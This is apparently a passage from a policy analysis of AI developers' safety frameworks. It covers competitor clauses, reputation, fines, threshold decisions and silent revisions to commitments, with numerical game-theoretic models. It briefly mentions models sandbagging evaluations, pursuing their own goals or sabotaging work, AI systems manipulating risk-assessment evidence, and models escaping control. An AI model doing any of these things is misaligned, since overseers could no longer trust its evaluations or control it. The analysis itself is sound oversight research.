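In section 4.3 ("Marginal risk") of its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The clause doesn't mention halting, but OpenAI's halt lasts until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so it could end the halt sooner by lowering that standard. The clause may apply before the rival releases its system, because it also covers development.

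OpenAI can use this clause only under the conditions described earlier, including that it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Another passage lets it take rivals' conduct into account without meeting those conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on those models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but a rival's release could still help persuade the group that OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, even if OpenAI never formally lowers its requirements.

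Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives the company more freedom than OpenAI has. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If similar models have few protections, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar capability. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of a careless rival, while Google may only have to match the rival's security. The passage also doesn't require Google to announce that it has adjusted its safeguards, as OpenAI must.

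Meta builds the comparison with rivals' models into its threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, the threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model hasn't met the threshold, so Meta doesn't need an escape clause. This may be the hardest version for outsiders to monitor, because the company wouldn't have to announce that a model had met the threshold or explain why it was making an exception.

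### Whether competitor clauses are a good idea

The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist group can already download an unprotected model that explains how to make a pathogen, another company achieves little by withholding a model that gives the same advice. If only one developer halts, careless developers could also overtake careful ones, as Karnofsky feared. Google similarly writes that some protections would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations adopted them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has warned that fixed thresholds could put developers at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but a halt does achieve less if an equally dangerous model is freely available.

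The argument is much weaker for a model that might act against its developers' wishes, because a second such model is another system that might escape control, however dangerous the first one is. Google's framework seems to reflect this. Its deployment criteria for models that can automate AI research don't list other companies' models among the considerations, although the security comparison remains. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause covers all its tracked categories, including self-improvement, but OpenAI would still have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That should be harder to argue for self-improvement than for misuse.

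The main objection is that developers can all use one another's conduct to justify lower standards. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its safeguards, it also lowers the baseline against which others measure theirs. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100. Three developers protect their models at 80, and then a fourth releases a comparable model protected at 40. A developer that must stay more protective than the fourth could drop to 41, and one that must only match it could drop to 40. All three could fall to roughly the fourth's level without breaking a promise, provided they could argue that overall risk had barely changed.

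If all four had stayed at 80, none could have used a clause that applies only when a rival has weaker safeguards, so such clauses can spread a fall in standards but don't start one. A clause based on what rivals are expected to do is more dangerous, because two developers could each cite the other's forthcoming release and carry on, even if both would have halted had they been sure that the other would. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done is therefore an important protection. Anthropic has also made its commitments depend partly on competitors. An agreement to halt together would remove much of the need for such clauses.

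A competitor clause also makes the original promise less informative. Suppose R = 8, C = 10 and h = 0, and that a developer that meets the trigger has a 50 percent chance of being able to use the clause without loss. A high-risk developer's expected loss from publishing then falls from 4.8 to 2.4, which is less than the 3 that a good reputation is worth, and a quarter of high-risk developers would publish. Outsiders could be only 80 percent confident that a developer that published was low-risk, whereas they could have been certain without the clause.

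### Why anyone would punish a breach

One source of R is the punishment by voters that deters a leader from backing down, which James Fearon called audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments in a public standoff can attack, back down or let the dispute continue, and the longer it continues, the more a leader suffers at home for backing down. Fearon argued that leaders who face stronger domestic audiences, as in democracies, can therefore signal their intentions more convincingly.

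A developer can raise its audience costs by repeating its promise to legislators, job applicants and customers. But these audiences may not want it to halt. If it carries on, customers get a better model sooner and investors get the revenue. Many people who would suffer from a catastrophe don't buy from the company, work for it or own its shares, so they may have to rely on governments to punish a breach.

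Reputation gives a developer another reason to keep its word. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson considered a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market does. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight. Everyone can foresee this, so the store has no reason to fight in the second-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

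Kreps and Wilson showed that this changes if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store likes fighting. An ordinary store will then fight early so that later competitors remain unsure. Suppose a competitor that enters would break even at a 50 percent chance of a price war. With ten towns left, the store can keep it out if competitors put the chance that the store likes fighting above 1 in 1,024. With one town left, that chance has to exceed one half.

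A developer also has more reason to protect its reputation if it expects to need it for longer. Suppose a developer that breaks its promise loses 3 in trust each year. If it expects to need that trust for four years, R is 12, and it halts when C is 10. If it expects its new model to settle the competition within two years, R is only 6, and it carries on. A developer may therefore care least about its reputation when it believes it is close to building an overwhelmingly powerful system, which is when the public most needs it to keep its promise.

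### Evidence from voluntary commitments

Punishing a developer for breaking a promise to halt also depends on finding out that it did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. AI companies' earlier promises to the White House didn't reliably meet even the first condition.

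Fifteen companies made those promises in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The promises covered eight subjects, including testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in about 76 percent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

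OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did particularly badly on the commitment to protect model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.

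The scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. A company could also score well while doing little, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if other conduct contradicted them. Many companies passed the indicators on watermarking audio and images because they didn't make models that produced either. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a company would stop developing or deploying a dangerous model, so a high score doesn't show that it would keep a promise to halt.

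Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help to sell a product. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies may keep some security measures secret, which could explain part of the gap on security. But the results are also what one would expect if companies mostly keep promises that are easy to keep or that commit them to things they would have done anyway.

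The White House set up no system to monitor the promises or inform the public about them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the promises had changed the companies' behaviour. R is likely to be small in such cases, even if the public cares a great deal, because people can't punish a breach they don't know about.

OpenAI's experience offers some evidence of what happens when a broken promise becomes public. In July 2023, the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team and, though the episode embarrassed it, continued to release new models.

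In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing detailed safety information. The letter put some pressure on the company but carried no penalty. Neither company had broken a promise to halt, and breaking one might provoke a stronger reaction. But these examples give a developer little reason to expect that its staff or critics would harm it nearly as much as a long halt would.

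Staff can also make it harder to act against a company's commercial interests. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The dispute wasn't about a halt threshold, but many of those employees had a financial stake in the company, which a long halt would also threaten. If employees responded to a halt by moving to a rival, they would raise C and make a breach more likely.

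### What the law adds to the cost

Legal penalties could raise R without relying on customers or staff. California's law and New York's forthcoming one penalise developers that depart from their own frameworks. The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

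The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that makes $10 billion a year.

| Law | Relevant violation | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Failing to follow its own published framework | $1 million per violation | Just under an hour |
| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to follow its own published framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Just under an hour, or about two and a half hours |
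| EU AI Act | Failing to meet its duties as a provider of general-purpose AI | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About eleven days |

These differences could change the developer's decision. Suppose a halt would cost it $1 billion, which the model represents as C = 10. A $1 million fine would raise R by only 0.01. The EU maximum would be $300 million, which would raise R by 3. That would take R from 8 to 11, for example, which is above C, so the developer would halt. But this assumes the developer expects the full fine, and regulators don't always find violations or impose the maximum.

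A small fine could still matter if an official finding gave customers or staff proof of a breach. Fines for repeated violations might also add up in California and New York, though it is unclear what counts as one violation in California. A regulator could impose a much larger total fine if it counted each day of prohibited training as a separate violation instead of treating the whole episode as one.

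These laws also require developers to report certain incidents. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York for safety incidents, and two days under the EU code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But a developer could continue past its halt threshold without causing any such incident, so these rules wouldn't necessarily reveal the breach.

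The Californian penalty also depends on which document the developer treats as its legal framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, rather than the Preparedness Framework. The same document serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond current legal requirements.

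The two documents describe the most dangerous cyber capabilities in almost identical words but prescribe different responses. The Preparedness Framework has the halt clause. In the newer document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't explicitly call for halting development.

A regulator could argue that the newer document implies a promise to halt development. In it, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that it shouldn't do so otherwise. But OpenAI also writes that the document's risk processes apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so they may not cover a model still in training. If they don't, OpenAI could break its promise to halt development without violating the framework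 that California enforces, and the state's fine for violations would add nothing to R.

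## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A developer that breaks its promise to halt loses R only if someone establishes that its model reached the threshold. The developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and announces the outcome itself. If it never announces that a model has reached the threshold, it may avoid both the losses from halting and the loss of R, because outsiders don't know that the promise applied.

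A promise to halt is less informative if the developer can avoid triggering it, much as it is if the promise has a competitor clause. If a developer whose model has the capability can avoid the trigger half the time without losing anything, then at R = 7 in the numerical model about 43 percent of high-risk developers would publish, and outsiders could be only 70 percent confident that a developer that published was low-risk.

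### From the choice of tests to the final decision

The developer first chooses the tests. Anthropic originally specified them in advance, but since October 2024 it has instead required an argument that each model is far enough from the thresholds. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but outsiders no longer know in advance which result would count against a model.

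The developer then has to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five has about an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer will keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but outsiders learned of the missing techniques only because the company reported them.

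Interpreting test results leaves even more room for judgement. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), distinguished between exploring what a model can do and establishing an upper limit on it. To establish a limit, a developer gives the model harder and harder tasks until it fails, then argues that the model would have to succeed at those tasks before anyone could use it to cause a catastrophe. Painter worried that companies' published results easily become exploratory, and that few outside experts check whether the tests adequately represent the threshold.

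He also expected such limits to become harder to establish. METR had spent months building AI research tasks that would occupy a skilled person for eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Once a model passes every test its developer can devise, the developer has to rely on other evidence that is usually harder for outsiders to see, such as how staff use the model or how well the company monitors it.

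Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally see the report after these two approve it. The board and the Trust have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

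Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, and if it finds that the model hasn't, this requirement doesn't apply. The Trust can request an outside review in other cases, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed the policy, but this covers procedure and not whether the company's conclusions were right.

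### How far frameworks constrain the finding

Most frameworks describe these steps less fully. On each of their 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies marks from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four areas and another for governance, and two more checked that the marks were consistent across companies. These are the results that bear most directly on the trigger:

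| Criterion | Highest score | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defines thresholds in words | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | Google DeepMind scored 25% |
| Defines thresholds in numbers | OpenAI among the few with any | Eight companies scored 10% or less |
| Explains how it draws out a model's full ability | 90% (OpenAI) | Five scored 0% |
| Says how often it will test | 100% (Anthropic) | Seven scored 10% or less |
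| Lets outsiders vet or shape the tests | No more than 25% | |
| Lets outsiders replicate the tests | 50% (Anthropic) | OpenAI came next, with 25% |
| Promises not to interfere with outside testers' findings | 0% | All twelve scored 0% |
| Sets out how it decides whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | xAI and Cohere scored 10% |
| Has a clear policy to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) | The other eight scored 25% or less |

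The companies did best where they only had to describe their own procedures and worst where an outsider could have contradicted them. A developer can have a detailed process for deciding whether to proceed but give outsiders no way to challenge the decision.

These scores measure the wording of the documents. A company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, or follow stricter procedures than it publishes. The scores also depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. Still, the zeros for non-interference are hard to attribute to the researchers' judgement. A favourable report is weak evidence if the company hired the testers and could have suppressed their findings.

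### Why silence should be bad news

According to a well-known argument, outsiders don't need to force a company to publish its results. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that a seller who can prove how good a product is will tend to do so, because buyers interpret silence as bad news.

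Suppose five developers test their models on the same set of dangerous tasks. The models complete 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of them, and each developer wants to look safe. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each model completes the average, 50 percent. The developers at 10 and 30 percent can look safer by publishing. Outsiders then know that the silent developers average 70 percent, so the one at 50 percent publishes too. The remaining two average 80 percent, so the developer at 70 percent also has a reason to publish. Only the developer at 90 percent stays silent, and outsiders can still work out its result.

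This works only if outsiders know that every developer ran the test. Suppose each developer had only an even chance of running it, and outsiders can't tell who did. A silent developer may then have no result to report. The developers at 70 and 90 percent both stay silent, and outsiders estimate that a silent developer's model completes about 59 percent of the tasks. The most dangerous model therefore looks much safer than it is, because outsiders can't distinguish its developer from those that never ran the test.

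Fixed reporting dates help with this. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and says it will disclose each redaction, so outsiders can at least notice a missing report or a gap in one. But companies don't always keep such promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share them. Outsiders can also infer less from missing results because companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of them. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, for example, could itself be dangerous.

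The argument also assumes that the seller can prove good news. For halt thresholds, good news is often harder to prove than bad. A developer can show that a model can break into a hardened network by letting experts watch it do so. But if the model fails, it might lack the ability, or the developer might not have tried hard enough to draw it out. The model might even have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer with a safe model may therefore be unable to distinguish itself from one that ran a weak test, so silence is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe.

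Outsiders can check some claims by testing a released model, but they usually can't test a model with its safeguards removed or before release, when the developer has to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Evaluators embedded in the company could see more. A developer may also report bad news itself, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

A numerical threshold seems to limit the developer's discretion. Whether xAI's model answered more than one restricted question in twenty can be settled by counting. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, applies to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

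But a numerical threshold shifts some of the developer's discretion to how it trains and tests the model. A developer can choose a lenient benchmark, test with few attempts, or train the model to refuse the test's particular questions. A verbal threshold is harder to evade on a technicality because it describes the danger itself. Ideally a developer would publish both. A model that exceeded the number would count as having reached the threshold, but one that stayed below it might still count if other evidence was bad enough.

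Numerical thresholds also need clear definitions. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that a model would reach its AI research threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of improvement, because researchers might run short of computing power, for example. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of improvement.

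According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's comparable test for self-improvement requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because the reference period is fixed, an outsider would know what to compare, though not exactly what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind's threshold also included twofold acceleration as an example, but the company later dropped the figure.

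### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A model that could do most AI research might speed up the arrival of every other dangerous capability, which is why several developers have a threshold for it. Anthropic's current version has two parts, and either is enough:

1. Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress is "dramatically" accelerating for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

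For the second part, Anthropic has to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a year, which together make training 9 times as effective. At twice that rate, a year would bring two years' progress, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. If Anthropic measured a 100-fold improvement in a year, the rate would have doubled if the normal yearly improvement were 9-fold, but not if it were 12-fold, because doubling would then require a 144-fold improvement.

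Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It therefore has to decide which past generations were developed without significant help and how fast its researchers would progress today without it, and an outsider cannot look up either answer.

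Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 crossed neither part of the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In September it again found that the acceleration test was not met. That month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

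Both findings can be right. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude may also speed up work that it doesn't lead and run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so the index alone can't show whether progress has doubled.

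Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index. The ratings could be too generous to Claude or too harsh, and outsiders can't repeat them without access to confidential research. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence. The recommendation applies to models that have crossed the threshold, but a developer may need equally reliable evidence to find out whether a model has crossed it.

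Outsiders could verify parts of the claim. Public models' benchmark scores and release dates give a rough measure of whether progress has doubled, though they leave out models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic keeps hiring many researchers, that is weak evidence that its models can't replace them. But without records of how Anthropic used its researchers' time and its computing power, outsiders would struggle to tell how much of any acceleration came from automation.

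The finding has consequences even though crossing the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to halt in every case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue certain goals in its safety roadmap at this threshold. The outside review and the promises to delay development in some competitive situations also depend on whether the threshold has been crossed.

### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

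Developers can make it less important to decide whether a threshold has been crossed by applying safeguards before anyone has decided. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had to apply the higher safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

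The ASL-3 safeguards include separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers, so a thief would need longer to copy the very large file of model weights. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these protections, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun preparing them because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

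Anthropic's public statements left its private view somewhat unclear. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, but that Anthropic couldn't rule it out. An online critique, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan sounds more worried than the formal position suggests, though one could also say "might be possible" of a risk one can't rule out.

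The strongest reason to trust a policy of applying safeguards whenever doubt remains is that it discourages bad testing, which leaves more doubt and so brings the safeguards sooner. If safeguards apply only after a positive finding, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. Outsiders can also check some safeguards more easily than they can check a capability, for example by trying to get past the systems that block dangerous requests.

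But the approach also let Anthropic avoid saying whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. A government wanting to know whether AI could now help amateurs make biological weapons learned only that Anthropic wasn't sure. The company could also still remove the protections if it later concluded that the model didn't need them. I would trust the threshold somewhat more as a guide to Anthropic's actions and less as a measure of its models' abilities.

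Caution was also fairly easy here, because the safeguards were ready and, according to Anthropic, the blocking systems added only moderate computing costs. When safeguards don't exist, the same rule requires a halt whenever doubt remains. Suppose a low-risk developer in the numerical model has a 10 percent chance of a positive finding but a 40 percent chance of being unable to rule out the capability before its safeguards are ready. At R = 7, its expected loss from publishing rises from 0.7 to 2.8, just below the 3 it could gain in reputation. At R = 8 the loss is 3.2, and even the low-risk developer would rather not publish. A strict rule about doubt could therefore discourage publication by the careful developers whose promises would be most useful.

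Anthropic faced a harder case in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier threshold for AI research. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

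The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. The sabotage report was a useful precaution that didn't depend on a finding that the model had the capability. But this time Anthropic decided it could rule the capability out, on evidence it considered uncomfortably subjective. Even when a rule requires safeguards in cases of doubt, the developer still decides how much doubt is enough.

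## How revisions change what a threshold tells outsiders

A developer that can rewrite its halt threshold can carry on without breaking its promise by changing the promise first. Its amendment cost, A, is what it loses by doing this. If A is smaller than the breach cost, R, the developer will amend rather than breach, so a large R gives outsiders little protection.

In the numerical model, the expected cost of publishing becomes

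p × min(R, A, max(C − h, 0)).

Suppose R = 12, C = 10 and h = 0. If developers couldn't amend their thresholds, any developer that met the trigger would halt, and only low-risk developers would publish. If they can amend at A = 2, a high-risk developer expects to lose only 1.2 by publishing, less than the 1.5 that its reputation is worth when both kinds publish. Both kinds therefore publish, and outsiders learn nothing. If A = 6, a high-risk developer expects to lose 3.6, more than the 3 that even a perfect reputation is worth, so only low-risk developers publish. But a low-risk developer that met the trigger would still amend, because it would lose 6 by amending and 10 by halting.

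| Amendment cost A | Who publishes | Outsiders' estimate of the chance that a publisher meets the trigger | What the publisher does if it meets the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Both kinds | 35% | Amends |
| 4 | Low-risk always, high-risk a quarter of the time | 20% | Amends |
| 6 | Low-risk only | 10% | Amends |
| 10 or more | Low-risk only | 10% | Halts |

Legal penalties can also achieve less when A is small. In the earlier example, the maximum EU fine raised R from 8 to 11, which led a developer with C = 10 to halt. If A were 6, that developer would amend its threshold whether R was 8 or 11.

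A is probably smaller than R in practice. California can fine a developer that departs from its own framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. A developer can also say that an amendment is an improvement, and outsiders often can't tell whether that's true. If it privately expects a model to meet the threshold next spring, it can rewrite the threshold this autumn, when few outsiders know that the old one was about to apply. It then mainly loses the trust of anyone who notices the change and suspects the reason.

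### Learning or temptation

A developer might loosen a threshold because it has learned something, perhaps that the old wording caught harmless models or relied on a test that didn't measure the danger. It might also loosen the threshold to avoid an approaching halt. Many real revisions probably involve some of both, but it helps to treat the two reasons as alternatives and ask how much the evidence should change an observer's belief about which one applies.

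Suppose, for illustration, that developers make 200 revisions to their thresholds, half because they have learned of a mistake and half because of temptation. The revisions that correct mistakes include 50 loosenings and 50 tightenings, while those due to temptation include 90 loosenings and 10 tightenings. An observer who sees a loosening should therefore put the chance that it was due to temptation at 90 in 140, or 64 percent. For a tightening, the chance is 10 in 60, or 17 percent.

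Now suppose the observer also knows that one of the developer's models was close to meeting the old threshold. Say this is true of 20 percent of revisions due to learning and 70 percent of those due to temptation, whichever way the threshold moved. That leaves 10 loosenings from learning and 63 from temptation, so the chance that temptation caused a given loosening rises to 86 percent.

The 20 percent figure is the easiest to dispute. Developers learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it, because they then run the hardest tests and find out where the wording is unclear. If half of all revisions due to learning happened close to the threshold, rather than 20 percent, the chance that temptation explains the revision would be 72 percent instead of 86. If closeness were equally common under both explanations, that chance would stay at 64 percent.

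The observer's conclusion in turn affects A. Suppose a developer would lose 7 if outsiders were certain that temptation had motivated the change, and proportionally less if they were unsure. If outsiders know that the threshold was both loosened and close to being met, A is 6 and no high-risk developers in the model publish. If they know only that it was loosened, A is 4.5 and about a ninth publish. If they know that the text changed but not how, A is 3.5 and about three sevenths publish. If they notice nothing, A is zero and all high-risk developers publish. How much outsiders can learn from a threshold when it first appears therefore depends partly on how well they expect to follow later changes to it.

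### What to look for in a revision

Besides the timing and direction of a change, an observer can look at how much notice the developer gave, what reasons it offered and what it added in return.

Advance notice of a revision helps outsiders judge the developer's motive, because a developer trying to avoid a halt needs the looser threshold to apply before it reaches the old one. If a developer announces in January that a looser threshold will apply from July, and reaches the old threshold in March, it must still halt deployment or break its commitment. A developer that is only correcting a mistake loses much less by waiting. An amendment that takes effect on the day it is published, shortly before a major release, should raise suspicion.

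Stated reasons are weaker evidence, since a developer tempted to avoid a halt can also write a persuasive explanation. They are more useful when outsiders can check them. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". But the laws in California and the EU set a yearly review as a minimum, so Microsoft could have complied without changing anything. The change was minor, and nothing suggests that Microsoft was avoiding a halt, but the stated reason better explains why the company was allowed to relax its promise than why it did so.

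Outsiders can also compare the reason for a revision with the part of the promise that changed. Learning that its tests are poor gives a developer a reason to change the "if" half of an if-then commitment, which defines the capability, but not much reason to weaken the "then" half, which sets out the developer's response. Meta changed the "then" half in April 2026. It had committed not to release a model in its "high" risk category, but its new framework lets it deploy such a model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. There is a reasonable argument for this, because an if-then commitment is supposed to let a developer proceed when its safeguards are good enough. Meta also stated the change plainly in its change log. But deployment now depends on Meta's own judgement of its safeguards.

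New commitments can offset a loosened one only if they constrain the developer in the same situation. Suppose a developer removes a promise to stop training and adds promises to publish quarterly reports, consult outside experts and train its staff in security. Its framework now has more commitments, and some may be valuable, but none requires it to stop training. An observer can check this by comparing what the old and new texts would require if the developer's next model met the threshold.

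### How much change developers disclose

An observer can't do any of this without knowing what changed. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how much a reader would learn from developers' own accounts of their revisions. The study drew on every public version Zhu could find of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with their changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, covering 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version.

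The study counted as a commitment any statement that bound the developer to a practice, whether strongly ("must") or weakly ("may"). For each one in an earlier version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it to another document. A change was material if it affected at least one of the following:

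- what the commitment covered
- the threshold or trigger
- who had to act
- how strong the obligation was
- what the developer would disclose
- what followed from a result

Rewording at the same strength didn't count, and a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as a weakening.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, Zhu classed the change as announced. If the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not what happened to it, the change was partially announced. If the account mentioned neither, the change was silent. Partially announced changes also count as silent on the strict reading, but not on the lenient one.

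Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account, 64 percent of material changes were silent under the strict reading and 30 percent under the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
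| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
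| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

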